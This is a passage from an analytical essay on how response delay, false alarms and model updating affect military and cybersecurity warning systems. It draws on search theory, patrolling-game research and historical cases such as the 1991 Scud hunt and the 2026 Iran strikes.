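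Under that version, a weapon system that is changed in any way after its first operational test must undergo "appropriate" further testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers use simulation and other automated tools where feasible, and look for new operating states. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. This passage of the directive does not explicitly mention retraining, but new parameters in a learned model are surely a change to the system.

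The wording sets no number of trials and no acceptable error rate, leaving both to the testers. It also mainly addresses unintended engagements, meaning force used against something the commander did not intend to attack. So a retrained model that missed more attacks would not obviously fail a test for degraded safety features, although the directive's general requirement that systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries could cover it.

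If changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms take it outside what senior officials approved before, they must approve it again, once before formal development and once before fielding. Several kinds of system are exempt from this review, including weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised defences that protect bases and ships from incoming missiles and similar attacks. The exempt systems must still be tested. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases.

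The directive excludes all cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon system, so it mostly does not apply to systems that only warn. An intrusion detector is exempt, and a missile-warning classifier that only notifies a command centre presumably is too. But the directive does cover weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or for ranking them. The same classifier, with its parameters unchanged, could be exempt in a warning centre and covered once engineers connected it to an interceptor battery.

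CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing part of this gap by treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* similarly argues that autonomy may come to lie more in networks of connected systems than in any one weapon. I think this describes warning systems too, because what matters is what people or machines do with the alarm.

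The White House memorandum requires testing and validation for all AI that national security agencies adopt, not only weapons. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor that continuously improves a warning system would need an approval process fast enough to keep up. The memorandum also places strong emphasis on speed and criticizes "undue bureaucracy". In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed revision of the directive might shorten testing, and asked how the Pentagon would limit that risk.

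Allied doctrine is more general. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the British standard, "appropriate human oversight", from a November 2024 Ministry of Defence publication. It quotes NATO's standard as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility. NATO's principles also call for testing throughout a system's life. None of these phrases specifies how much retesting a model needs after it has learned from new data in service.

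The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan listing the changes it will make and how it will test each one. Once the agency has approved the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. A warning centre could use the same kind of plan for changes to its threshold.

### Frozen models or frequent updates

The best reason to freeze a model between releases is to let evidence about it accumulate. If the maintainers of the invented system install a new version every month, about four versions in ten will be replaced before being tested on a single attack. Raven Sentry, the model that forecast Taliban attacks, had this problem because its developers kept tuning it after analysts had rated it. Freezing also lets operators learn how the model behaves and gives an adversary who plants false labels fewer chances to influence it.

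Advocates of frequent updates can reply that the evidence about a frozen model becomes outdated, because last year's detection rate was measured against last year's attackers. An adversary who finds a way past a frozen model can also keep using it until the next release. Successive versions usually differ so little that much of the evidence about one applies to the next.

The case for more frequent releases rests on the attacks that go undetected between them. Suppose attackers adopt a method that the model misses and use it for four attacks a year. With annual releases, the maintainers wait six months on average for the next one, and about two more attacks go undetected in that time. Directive 3000.09 addresses this danger by requiring tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. Senior reviewers must see this demonstrated before they approve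 fielding.

But even if the invented system can be updated quickly, a monthly update would often contain no confirmed attacks, so the model would learn mostly from false alarms. The thirteen replays in which updating did no net harm involved network traffic, where examples are much easier to get.

For a system with ten attacks a year, the case for freezing the learned part of the model seems stronger, if the maintainers have a quick way to handle a known new method. They can write a separate rule for it and run the rule alongside the model. For example, if attackers have started arriving on foot by day, the rule can raise an alarm on daytime arrivals on foot near the border post. The rule can only add alarms, so it can't make the system miss a threat it would have caught before, unless the extra alarms overwhelm the staff. The maintainers can estimate the added work in an afternoon by running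 the rule on last year's 10,000 events and counting how many it flags. They can then include the rule in the next release, after a full replay and a side-by-side trial.

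## How a moving adversary reduces the value of a warning

Even a correct alarm only shows where a threat was when the sensors detected it. If the threat then leaves at speed *S*, after time *t* it could be anywhere within a distance *St*, which is a circle of area

*A* = π(*St*)².

The area that responders have to search grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the area. A mobile missile launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 140 km² after ten minutes and 5,000 km² after an hour. In the earlier example, a patrol took 40 minutes to reach the site of an alarm, and by then vehicles moving at that speed could be anywhere within about 2,200 km².

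Roads and terrain reduce these figures. On a single road without junctions, the launcher would be somewhere along 13 km of road after ten minutes or 80 km after an hour, so doubling the delay only doubles the search. On a road network, the search grows almost as fast as it would if the launcher could move in any direction. With a grid of roads 5 km apart, the launcher can reach about 40 km of road in ten minutes and 1,300 km in an hour. Searching a 100-metre-wide strip along all those roads would still cover only 130 km² instead of 5,000 km².

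If mountains or a border block three-quarters of the directions, the search area shrinks to a quarter, but the area still quadruples each time the delay doubles. Time the crew spend packing up helps the searchers mainly at the start. If the crew need five minutes before they can drive off, the area after ten minutes falls from 140 km² to 35 km², while the area after an hour falls only from about 5,000 km² to about 4,200 km². Terrain can also make the search harder, since woods and tunnels may hide the launcher from the sensors.

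### The flaming datum problem

In the Second World War, a torpedoed ship often marked where a submarine had just been. The convoy's escorts then had to find the submarine as it fled, a task that became known as the flaming datum problem. Hohzaki and Washburn (2001) point out in *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* that the same problem arises on land when sensors locate a missile launch from a vehicle.

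Suppose a helicopter can search an area *ρ* per hour and spreads its effort evenly over the expanding circle. At time *t*, its chance of finding the submarine is about *ρ*/(π*S*²*t*²) per hour. Adding this up from the helicopter's arrival at time *τ* to its departure at time *T* gives the expected number of detections,

*Z* = (*ρ*/π*S*²) × (1/*τ* − 1/*T*),

and the chance of at least one detection is

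*P* = 1 − exp(−*Z*).

Hohzaki and Washburn use a search rate of 200 square nautical miles an hour, the rate of a sensor that moves at 100 knots and covers a strip two nautical miles wide. Their submarine has a top speed of 15 knots. The table applies the formula to these figures.

| Delay before the search starts | Area at that time (square nautical miles) | Chance of detection, unlimited search | Chance of detection, search ends at three hours |
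|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 177 | 43% | 38% |
| One hour | 707 | 25% | 17% |
| Two hours | 2,827 | 13% | 5% |

With unlimited search time, doubling the delay halves the expected number of detections. A second helicopter could make up for that, but if the submarine were twice as fast, it would take four helicopters to keep the same chance of detection.

Early minutes of delay reduce the chance of detection much more than later ones. Lengthening the delay from 30 minutes to 35 lowers the chance by about five percentage points, while going from 120 minutes to 125 lowers it by only half a point. If a helicopter arrives after half an hour, half of all its expected detections occur in the next half hour, however long it stays.

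The formula assumes that the searchers know exactly where and when the submarine was, that the submarine cannot tell where they are, and that they search at a constant rate. It also assumes that the chance of detection at each moment is independent of the last. Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, calls this independence assumption questionable because real searchers and targets follow continuous paths.

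To test the formula, Washburn had officer-students play the game on a screen. The evader had a ten-second head start, and the pursuer then had 50 seconds to catch the evader without seeing them. In three of the four combinations of pursuer speed and sensor width, a statistical test did not reject the formula. In the fourth, where the formula gives a 46% chance of capture, pursuers did clearly worse. Washburn thought a lack of skill might hurt pursuers more than evaders in this game. The formula therefore seems good enough for comparing delays, though it may slightly overstate the searcher's chances.

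### What a limited battery changes

A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water, and the power it needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed. In Hohzaki and Washburn's model, a typical submarine can hold 15 knots for only about 2.3 hours. They could not solve the resulting game exactly, so they calculated limits on the expected number of detections.

If the submarine starts with a full battery, the battery limit makes little difference in a short search. When the helicopter searches from half an hour to three hours after the sighting, the submarine can keep up its top speed for most of that time, and the expected number of detections is about 0.47, the same as without a battery limit. If the battery is only a quarter full, the submarine has to start at about 13 knots and slow down once the search begins. The expected number of detections then rises to between 0.67 and 0.82, and the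 chance of detection rises from 38% to roughly 50%.

This gain depends on the searchers knowing that the battery is low. If they assume it is full, they spread their effort over too large a circle.

The target's limited battery matters more in a long search. If search time is unlimited and the target starts with a full battery, Hohzaki and Washburn's formula guarantees the searcher about a 54% chance of finding it after a half-hour delay, compared with 43% if the battery were unlimited. The chance is 39% rather than 25% after one hour, and 30% rather than 13% after two. A helicopter cannot stay out indefinitely, but a force that can keep replacing its aircraft may recover some of the chance it lost by arriving late.

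### Why the target should be unpredictable

If the searchers know the submarine's speed, they can limit the search to the edge of the circle. *Where to Dip?* (Ben Yoash, Atkinson and Kress, 2018) studies a helicopter that hovers, lowers a sonar into the water, and then moves to the next point. In the paper's main example, the submarine moves at 8 knots, the helicopter arrives two hours after the sighting, and the sonar has a range of two miles.

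If the submarine holds that speed on a straight but unknown course, it is 16 miles from where it started, and the first dip has a 4% chance of finding it. The crew can then spiral outwards until they have covered every direction. If the submarine instead picks its speed at random so that it is equally likely to be anywhere within those 16 miles, the first dip's chance falls to 1.6%. A first dip after one hour would have had a chance of about 6%, because the chance is inversely proportional to the square of the time elapsed.

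Speed still helps a predictable submarine. Doubling the submarine's speed from 8 to 16 knots more than quadrupled the number of dips the helicopter needed for a full spiral, whereas halving the helicopter's speed increased that number by less than 30%.

It is therefore a mistake to always flee at top speed or always stop close to the start. In Hohzaki and Washburn's model, the submarine plans the fastest track it can manage, then multiplies its speed by a random fraction. Higher fractions must be more likely, with a 50% chance of exceeding 71%, because most of the circle's area is near its edge. If speed is the only limit, this strategy limits expected detections to the figure from the plain formula, wherever the searchers look. Searchers can guarantee at least that figure by spreading their effort evenly, so neither side can do better.

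Washburn's students learned this by playing the game. One pursuer searched in spirals for several rounds without success before realising that the evader had returned to the centre and stayed there. The pursuer then stopped looking for a perfect track and began to vary the search.

### Reaching a target before a deadline

Some attackers stay in one place until they finish, so responders need to arrive in time rather than search a growing area. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015), in *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, model this as a game on a network of places and roads. Each target has a value and a deadline, the time an attack there takes to succeed. The attacker watches the patroller and chooses when and where to strike. When an alarm goes off, the patroller can stop the attack only by reaching the target before the deadline.

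Suppose a guard post is ten minutes' drive from each of four equally valuable sites, every road between the sites runs through the post, and an attack takes 15 minutes. If the alarm identifies the site, the guard can spend four minutes checking the alarm and still arrive in time. If the check takes six minutes, every attack succeeds.

Uncertainty about the location can be just as damaging. If the alarm shows only that one of the four sites is under attack, the guard, who has time to visit just one, stops a quarter of attacks. If attacks took 30 minutes, the guard could visit two and stop half.

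A partly reliable alarm falls in between. In one of Basilico and colleagues' examples, the alarm indicates the right target 60% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time, and no particular target 10% of the time. With that alarm, the guard in the 15-minute example would stop 62.5% of attacks by going to the indicated target, or to a random one if the alarm indicated none.

Planning the response is difficult when a patroller has time to visit several targets. Basilico and colleagues proved that finding the best plan on a general network is computationally hard, and so is finding one arbitrarily close to the best. Their exact method could handle only about 16 targets in the worst cases. Planning is much easier on borders and perimeters, because the patroller only has to decide how far to go in each direction.

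When the alarm never misses an attack and never goes off falsely, the patroller should stay at the best-placed point and wait. Moving around, which patrols usually do to be unpredictable, would only help the attacker, who in this model can see the patroller and will strike when the patroller is at the worst point on the route. The patroller can still be unpredictable after the alarm by choosing at random which targets to visit.

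Basilico and colleagues applied the model to the site of Expo 2015, the world's fair in Milan, with about 170 targets and average deadlines of 5 to 7.5 minutes. The best place for the guard to wait was near the centre. In the solution for one alarm, the guard chose at random among 18 routes, each of which reached six to eight targets in time. The researchers set the targets' values and deadlines by rules of thumb from public information, so the example shows that the method can handle a site of that size, but not how well it would protect one.

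### More patrols and more attackers

If no patroller can reach a target before its deadline, alarms there provide no protection. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2016), in *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems*, calculate the smallest number of patrollers that puts every target within reach of at least one. The calculation is easy for rings and branching networks without loops, but hard for networks in general.

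The longer responders take to set out, the more patrols they need to cover the same border. Suppose attacks along a 60 km border take ten minutes and patrols drive at 60 km/h. Each patrol can reach an attack within 10 km in either direction before it ends, so three patrols are enough. If responders lose five minutes before setting out, each patrol can reach only 5 km either way, and the border needs six.

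A patroller that must leave to refuel or recharge creates another gap. In *Energy as a Concealable State*, Mareddy (2026) simulated a drone that guards four targets far from its base, with an alarm that identifies the target under attack. Against a worst-case attacker, a drone with enough charge for 12 moves stopped no attacks, while one with enough for 28 stopped about 70%. Better alarms would not make up for the charge the drone spends flying to the targets and back. An attacker who watches the drone head for its base could also guess when its battery is low, though Mareddy had not yet tested how much this helps the attacker.

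An attacker with several teams can also use one attack to draw the patroller away from another. In the example with four sites, a patroller who answers an alarm at the northern site is then 20 minutes from the other three, where attacks take 15 minutes, so a second team can succeed at any of them. De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, illustrate the problem with three of the November 2015 attacks in Paris, at places no more than about 1,150 metres apart. They found that overestimating or underestimating the number of attacking teams by one can leave the defender with an arbitrarily small share of the protection that a correct estimate would have given.

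### Missed attacks and false alarms

The advice to wait for an alarm becomes less reliable when the alarm can miss attacks. Suppose a guard protects two sites ten minutes apart, and attacks take 25 minutes. By driving back and forth, the guard visits each site every 20 minutes and stops every attack without an alarm. A guard who waited at one site would fail to stop any attack on the other site that the alarm missed.

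Waiting can still be better when one position is far superior to the rest. Basilico and colleagues (2015) constructed a case in which a guard at the best position could stop every attack that set off an alarm, while a guard at the second-best could guarantee only half the possible payoff. The attacker would strike when a moving guard was out of position, so waiting remained the best strategy even when the alarm missed up to half the attacks. In the Expo example, it remained best with at least 30% of attacks missed.

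The same researchers later showed that such results depend heavily on the layout. *A Security Game Combining Patrolling and Alarm–Triggered Responses* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2016) proves that when alarms can miss attacks, waiting for an alarm can be arbitrarily worse than patrolling. Its method looks for a circuit that returns to each target in a chosen group before that target's deadline, then plans, for each point on the circuit, how to respond to an alarm. The patrol catches attacks on that group that the alarms miss, while the alarms help protect the other targets.

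False alarms have received less attention. The 2016 paper describes a 2013 model that included both false alarms and misses, with each sensor covering one target. In that model, finding a good patrol was impractical even with five targets. The later models of uncertain location assume no false alarms.

This omission matters because a patroller who answers a false alarm is out of position. If each of the invented system's 200 alarms takes a patrol away from its post for two hours, it is away for 400 hours a year, or about 5% of the time. Attacks at random times would coincide with an absence about once every two years, but attackers who watched the patrol could wait for an absence or cause one by staging a harmless gathering. The game's strategy of responding to every alarm therefore cannot apply directly to a warning system with 4% precision.

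In *To Signal or Not To Signal*, Bondi, Oh and colleagues (2020) model drones that search wildlife parks for poachers and can switch on lights to scare them away. Their model also leaves out false alarms, partly because people can check the video. The drones sometimes miss poachers, and a defender who ignores this when planning can end up worse off than with no drones at all.

A warning light reaches poachers immediately, so it can deter an attack that no ranger could reach in time. It works only if poachers believe that a ranger may be near. Suppose a poacher gains 1 from a successful hunt and loses 3 if caught. Continuing is then not worthwhile if rangers are near at least one in four of the lights. Bondi and colleagues found that switching on lights when the drone has detected nobody can also help, because poachers do not know whether a drone has seen them. But trees may hide the light,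 and a plan that ignores this can fail badly.

### When a late response still has value

The fixed deadline makes a response that is one minute late as useless as no response. This is realistic if the only aim is to stop something that happens at a single moment, such as an explosion or a missile launch, but less so when nobody knows exactly how long an attack will take. If attacks last anywhere from 20 to 40 minutes with equal probability, a patrol that arrives after 30 minutes will stop half of them. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) describes a version of the 2013 patrolling game with random attack durations.

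Other attacks do more harm the longer they continue. In the main game of *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*, the attacker chooses the location that maximises the expected time until discovery. An intruder copying files from a network has a similar aim. If the copying runs at a steady rate for ten hours, a response after five hours still saves half the files. Each hour of delay loses the same number of files, whereas with a fleeing submarine most of the loss from delay comes early.

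Basilico and colleagues set the deadlines at Expo 2015 by estimating how long an attacker would need to escape, for instance by blending into the crowd. A patrol that arrives after the deadline knows where the attacker was but not where the attacker has gone, so it then faces the flaming datum problem. It can still search the surroundings, help the injured and collect evidence for the outcome label.

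For a forecasting system, the deadline for acting on a warning depends on how far ahead the warning comes and on what the response is. Raven Sentry usually gave more than 48 hours' warning of an attack, so a few hours of review would still have left time to reinforce a threatened town. The same delay might have been too long for catching the attackers at a meeting place, since a group on foot at 5 km/h could be anywhere in about 700 km² after three hours.

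## Where the time goes between an alarm and a response

Response delay consists of sensing, processing, human review, authorisation, and travel. The invented system's patrol reaches the site 40 minutes after an alarm, and that time might be divided as follows.

| Part | Minutes | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 2 | The sensor needs several observations to form a track |
| Processing | 1 | Software combines the data and scores the event |
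| Human review | 8 | An analyst checks the alarm against other sources |
| Authorisation | 5 | A commander has to be reached and has to agree |
| Travel | 24 | The patrol drives to the site |

People spend 13 of the 40 minutes, about a third, checking and deciding. Military organisations seldom publish a breakdown like this, so analysts usually have to infer the human share of real delays from what happened.

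### Scud launchers in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from launchers mounted on trucks. Launches were easy to see. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) quotes a British special forces sergeant who said the fireball was visible from 30 miles away across open desert, and that the crew moved the launcher immediately after firing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992), the Pentagon estimated that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes. By then, an aircraft would have 78 square miles (about 200 km²) to search.

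Responses that began with soldiers on the ground took much longer than ten minutes. A British team that found a target sent a message to the air campaign's control centre in Riyadh, which passed it to a radar aircraft, which passed it to a strike aircraft. Rosenau reports that bombs fell 50 minutes or more after the team identified the target. The strike aircraft were already in the air, and one flying at 800 km/h from 200 km away would have arrived in 15 minutes, so most of the delay probably came from people relaying messages and making decisions. Some teams got so frustrated that they attacked Iraqi vehicles themselves with shoulder-fired missiles.

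Fifty minutes was also too long to stop a launch. Rosenau says Iraqi crews had cut setup and firing time from the Soviet standard of up to 90 minutes to less than half an hour. Kipphut's *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* (2003) gives 60 to 90 minutes, which would have left a little time for an attack. Kipphut also reports that US planners had counted on one to three hours' warning of launch preparations, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had told them in December 1990 that the signs they were relying on would not exist.

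Aircraft patrolled the launch areas around the clock, and on 42 occasions their crews saw a launcher themselves, without waiting for a relayed report, but they could attack in only eight of these cases. (The pseudonymous essay *Square Peg in a Round Hole* says they saw 42 launches, not launchers.) A pilot who saw a launch from 30 miles away could have arrived in about four minutes, before the launcher had moved more than two miles. The crew then had to find it on infrared and radar, where it looked almost the same as any other truck. The same essay describes a prewar test in which aircrews had less than a 50% chance of finding a launcher even with its exact coordinates. Kipphut says more than 80% of the launches took place at night.

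Aircrews and special forces claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, but Kipphut found no technical evidence that they had destroyed any. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* cites the Air Force's postwar survey, which concluded that most and possibly all of the 100 were decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled Scuds. Some launchers may still have been destroyed. Postwar estimates put Iraq's fleet at about 36, and UN inspectors later accounted for 10 or 19, depending on the source, but Iraq may have hidden the others.

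The hunt may still have hindered the crews. Iraq fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day after that, although the rate rose again in the last week of the war. Rosenau also points out that after the first week Iraq fired at Israel and at the Arab states at about the same rate, even though special forces were searching only the area from which it fired at Israel.

### What killing launchers after they fire can achieve

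A strike on an empty launcher comes too late for the missile it has just fired, but it prevents later launches. Shaver and Mesic (1995), in *Calculating the Utility of Attacks Against Ballistic Missile Transporter-Erector-Launchers*, a study by the research organisation RAND, worked out how many. Suppose a launcher has *N* missiles available, and after each launch the attacker destroys it with probability *p*. The expected number of missiles it fires is

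(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*) / *p*.

A launcher with ten missiles fires all ten if nobody attacks it. If *p*, the chance of killing it after each shot, is 0.2, it fires 4.5 on average, and if *p* is 0.5, it fires two. Even a fairly low chance of a kill is worth having, because the launcher faces that chance after every shot. The number fired varies a lot, though, and at *p* = 0.2 about one launcher in seven would still fire all ten.

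Response delay affects *p*. Suppose aircraft that arrive after ten minutes have a 20% chance of finding and destroying the launcher. The search formula for a fleeing target gives them about an 11% chance if they arrive after 20 minutes, so the launcher would fire an average of 6.4 missiles instead of 4.5.

Shaver and Mesic did not work out what it would take to reach any particular value of *p*, and they acknowledged that history gives reason for scepticism. The 1991 record supports that scepticism. If none of the 88 launches led to a kill, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3.4% on *p*. At that limit, a launcher with ten missiles would still fire 8.6 of them on average.

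The benefit also depends on the enemy having many more missiles than launchers. The enemy could reduce it by buying more launchers, and if each launcher had only one missile, strikes after launch would bring no benefit. Launchers that draw on a shared store can fire the missiles that destroyed launchers would have used, but Shaver and Mesic found that this makes little difference once *p* is above about 0.2.

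Continuous tracking would remove the need to search, because the attacker would still know where the launcher was when the weapon arrived. In *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald (2021) modelled whether radar satellites could continuously track mobile nuclear missile launchers. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, which would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to put mobile missiles at serious risk, because countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat the system.

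### Iran in 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, they could keep armed drones over Iranian missile bases for hours, which the coalition of 1991 could not do. Most of the travel therefore took place before the alarm. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) reports that commanders could order strikes almost instantly, and that drones caught some launchers as they came out of their tunnels. After a launch, satellites detected the heat and passed the coordinates to drones and jets already over Iran.

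The crews spent little time in the open because they loaded the missile and entered its data inside the base, which could take an hour. They could then fire from a prepared site in as little as ten minutes. At an improvised site, steadying the truck and redoing the calculations could add as much as 30 minutes. An Israeli drone operator interviewed in JNS's *Inside the Israeli Air Force's hunt for Iran's launchers* (2026) said that launchers fired within minutes of emerging and that the crews had become faster since the war of June 2025.

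The operator's first mission shows that some delay remains even when the drone is already there. Two missiles were standing upright and could launch within seconds. Another drone attacked one of them and missed, and then the operator's own shot hit it. Both drones missed another launcher that was preparing to fire, but the operator had time to work out what had gone wrong and try again. The last weapon took unusually long to arrive because the drone was at the limit of its range and altitude, but it hit before the launcher fired. A quicker launcher crew would have fired first, however fast the people watching had decided to strike.

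It is unclear how many launchers this approach destroyed. The Israeli Air Force said it had put about 335 out of use in the first 24 days, or some 70% of Iran's launch capacity. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that, according to a confidential CIA analysis, Iran still had about 75% of its prewar mobile launchers, and Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* cites a similar figure of 70%. If 335 launchers were 70% of the total, Iran started with about 480, and the CIA's figure would mean it had lost only about 120.

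Part of the gap may come from what "out of use" means. A launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance cannot fire, but it can return to service once someone clears the rubble. By May, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. The intelligence could also be wrong. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, a former CIA analyst warns that estimates of Iran's arsenal can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information.

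Some launcher kills are better documented than any in 1991. To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities* (2026) describes commercial satellite photographs of launchers near Shiraz that had apparently left a tunnel and been hit before they could fire. Hvylya's *Israel claims 300 missile launchers destroyed* reports that the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann credited the successes to prewar intelligence on bases and routes and to constant drone surveillance, both of which preceded any alarm.

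The gains also seem to have slowed. Israel was already claiming more than 300 launchers by about March 9, and added only about 35 in the next two weeks. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) likewise reported on March 13 that a week of intensive strikes had barely changed the number remaining. The strikes had probably hit the easiest launchers to find first. Iranian fire still fell steeply, from as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day to seven on the following Thursday. The drop could be due to destroyed launchers, blocked tunnels, or crews that stayed underground, and we can't tell from it how many launchers fired and got away.

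### Ukraine and AI targeting aids

Artillery in Ukraine provides some of the clearest timings. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, studied the first months of the war and reported in November 2022 that Russian guns could fire within about three to five minutes if a drone had found the target and its operators were in direct contact with the battery. Targets found in other ways took around half an hour. Much of the extra time was presumably spent passing the information through people and headquarters.

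Guns can move before return fire arrives. BAE Systems, which makes the truck-mounted Archer howitzer, says it can drive off within about half a minute of firing. If the crew did that and drove at 40 km/h, the gun would be about 1.7 km away when shells landed three minutes after it fired. A towed gun takes several minutes to pack up and might still be there. But a drone that stays overhead can follow either gun, so leaving quickly protects them less than it did in 1991.

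Software has probably shortened the human part of the delay, but it is unclear by how much. Press reports in 2022 credited GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that assigns targets to nearby guns, with cutting the time to engage a target from 20 minutes to about one. No published trial appears to support that figure.

The best-known American targeting aid is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts data from many sensors on one map and uses AI to suggest targets. A US Army targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that it was possible to approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. In a 2024 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that an Army corps using Maven aimed for 20 people to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell of about 2,000.

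These figures come from the system's users, so they are somewhat better evidence than a vendor's claims, but neither measures the time from detection to strike. Saving 75 seconds would hardly have mattered in a 50-minute chain like that of 1991. Greater speed may also reduce accuracy. According to the same Bloomberg report, soldiers recognised tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% in snow.

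### Network intrusions

Defenders of computer networks have much better records of delay, because software logs the time of nearly every event. But most published figures come from security companies, which benefit when attackers seem fast and customers seem slow to respond.

CrowdStrike, which sells detection software, measures how long intruders take to move from the first machine they enter to another one. In its annual reports, the average for criminal intrusions was 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest cases took 51 seconds and 27 seconds respectively. Once intruders have spread, disconnecting the first machine no longer removes them.

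Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that companies hire after a breach, measures how long intruders are inside a network before anyone notices. The median for 2024 was 11 days. It was 10 days when the victims found the intrusion themselves, 26 when an outsider told them, and 5 when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, and organisations that call in Mandiant are not a typical sample.

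The two companies studied different cases, so the comparison is rough, but 11 days is about 330 times as long as 48 minutes. Reviewing alarms a few minutes faster would have made no difference to the typical intrusion in Mandiant's records, because either no alarm had gone off or nobody had recognised it as important. Most of the 11 days comes before response delay begins, but it gives the intruder the same kind of head start.

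Review time matters much more for intrusions that raise a prompt alarm. Software can cut a machine off from the network in seconds, so almost all of the remaining delay comes from human review. CrowdStrike has long recommended detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and containing it within 60. A team that took the full 60 minutes would contain the average criminal intrusion of 2025 about half an hour too late. To contain a 27-second case in time, the software would have to act before anyone had looked at the alarm.

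### How false alarms lengthen the queue

An analyst investigating a false alarm cannot look at a real one. Vectra AI, another company that sells detection software, surveyed 2,000 security analysts in 2023 and reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with two-thirds of them. Vectra has an interest in that conclusion, and the numbers are analysts' own estimates, but independent research supports the general complaint. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts at security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks for attacks. Many of the alarms that analysts called false had correctly detected the activity they were designed to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Working that out often takes knowledge of the organisation that the detector lacks.

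A standard formula from queueing theory shows how quickly the delay can grow. If one analyst handles alarms in order of arrival, the average time from an alarm to the end of its review is

*s* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average time spent on one review and *u* is the share of the time that the analyst is busy. The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random and that review times vary widely. If a review takes 20 minutes and the analyst is busy 60% of the time, the average is 50 minutes. At 95% it is 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, of which only 20 minutes is spent on the alarm itself.

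Cutting false alarms can therefore save far more time than speeding up each review. In *NoDoze* (2019), Hassan and colleagues ranked alarms by how unusual the chain of events behind them was, which cut false alarms by 84% in their tests. If nearly all alarms are false, the same cut would leave the analyst who is busy 95% of the time busy only about 15% of the time, and the average delay would fall from nearly seven hours to 24 minutes.

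False alarms may also slow the analyst down. In a 2023 experiment by Layman and Roden, participants sorted simulated intrusion alarms, of which either 50% or 86% were false. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer and found about the same share of the real attacks. More of what it reported was wrong, which is partly to be expected because it had more false alarms to mistake for attacks. If reviews in the earlier example also took 40% longer, or 28 minutes instead of 20, the analyst would be busy 84% of the time instead of 60%, and the average delay would rise from 50 minutes to almost three hours.

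By the same arithmetic, the 75 seconds Maven saves on each target matter more when targets are queued. If 28 candidates arrived an hour and an officer needed two minutes for each, the officer would be busy 93% of the time and the average candidate would wait half an hour for a decision. At 45 seconds each, the average wait would be just over a minute.

The invented system does not have this problem. With 200 alarms a year and eight minutes per review, an alarm waits, on average, less than two seconds for earlier reviews to finish. Halving the false alarms would save staff work but would not speed up the response, except on a day when many alarms arrived together.

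A centre with a long queue can also review the highest-scoring alarms first, so that a likely attack doesn't wait behind hundreds of doubtful ones. But a new method of attack, which the classifier scores low, will then wait longest.

### What a better classifier or faster review could save

In the invented system, cutting the review from eight minutes to two would reduce the delay before the patrol arrives from 40 minutes to 34. Vehicles fleeing at 40 km/h could then be anywhere in an area of about 1,600 km², down from 2,200 km². Removing both review and authorisation would reduce the delay to 27 minutes and the area to about 1,000 km². Basing the patrol ten minutes from the site instead of 24 would reduce the delay to 26 minutes and keep all the checks.

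The patrol could also set out as soon as the alarm sounded and turn back if the analyst dismissed it. The 13 minutes of checking and approval would then overlap with the drive, and the delay would again be 27 minutes. At 4% precision, 24 out of 25 of these departures would be for false alarms. A better classifier would make early departures more practical by reducing the number of wasted trips. It would also help with sending drones and aircraft on patrol, since there are never enough of them to wait everywhere.

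A classifier could also shorten sensing by recognising a threat from fewer observations. But an earlier score rests on less evidence, so it would normally produce more false alarms at the same detection rate. And if the analyst still had to wait for the next observations, the delay would only move from sensing to review.

Better scores and faster review can't shorten a drive or a weapon's flight, or reveal a truck under a bridge. They also do little about the time before there is anything to detect. An Iranian crew that prepares its missile inside a mountain is visible for perhaps ten minutes, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may look like an employee until the first unusual command.

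## How long to check a warning before acting

In the hypothetical system, an analyst's review and a commander's approval take 13 of the 40 minutes before a patrol arrives. These checks are worthwhile only if the mistakes they prevent would do more harm than the delay.

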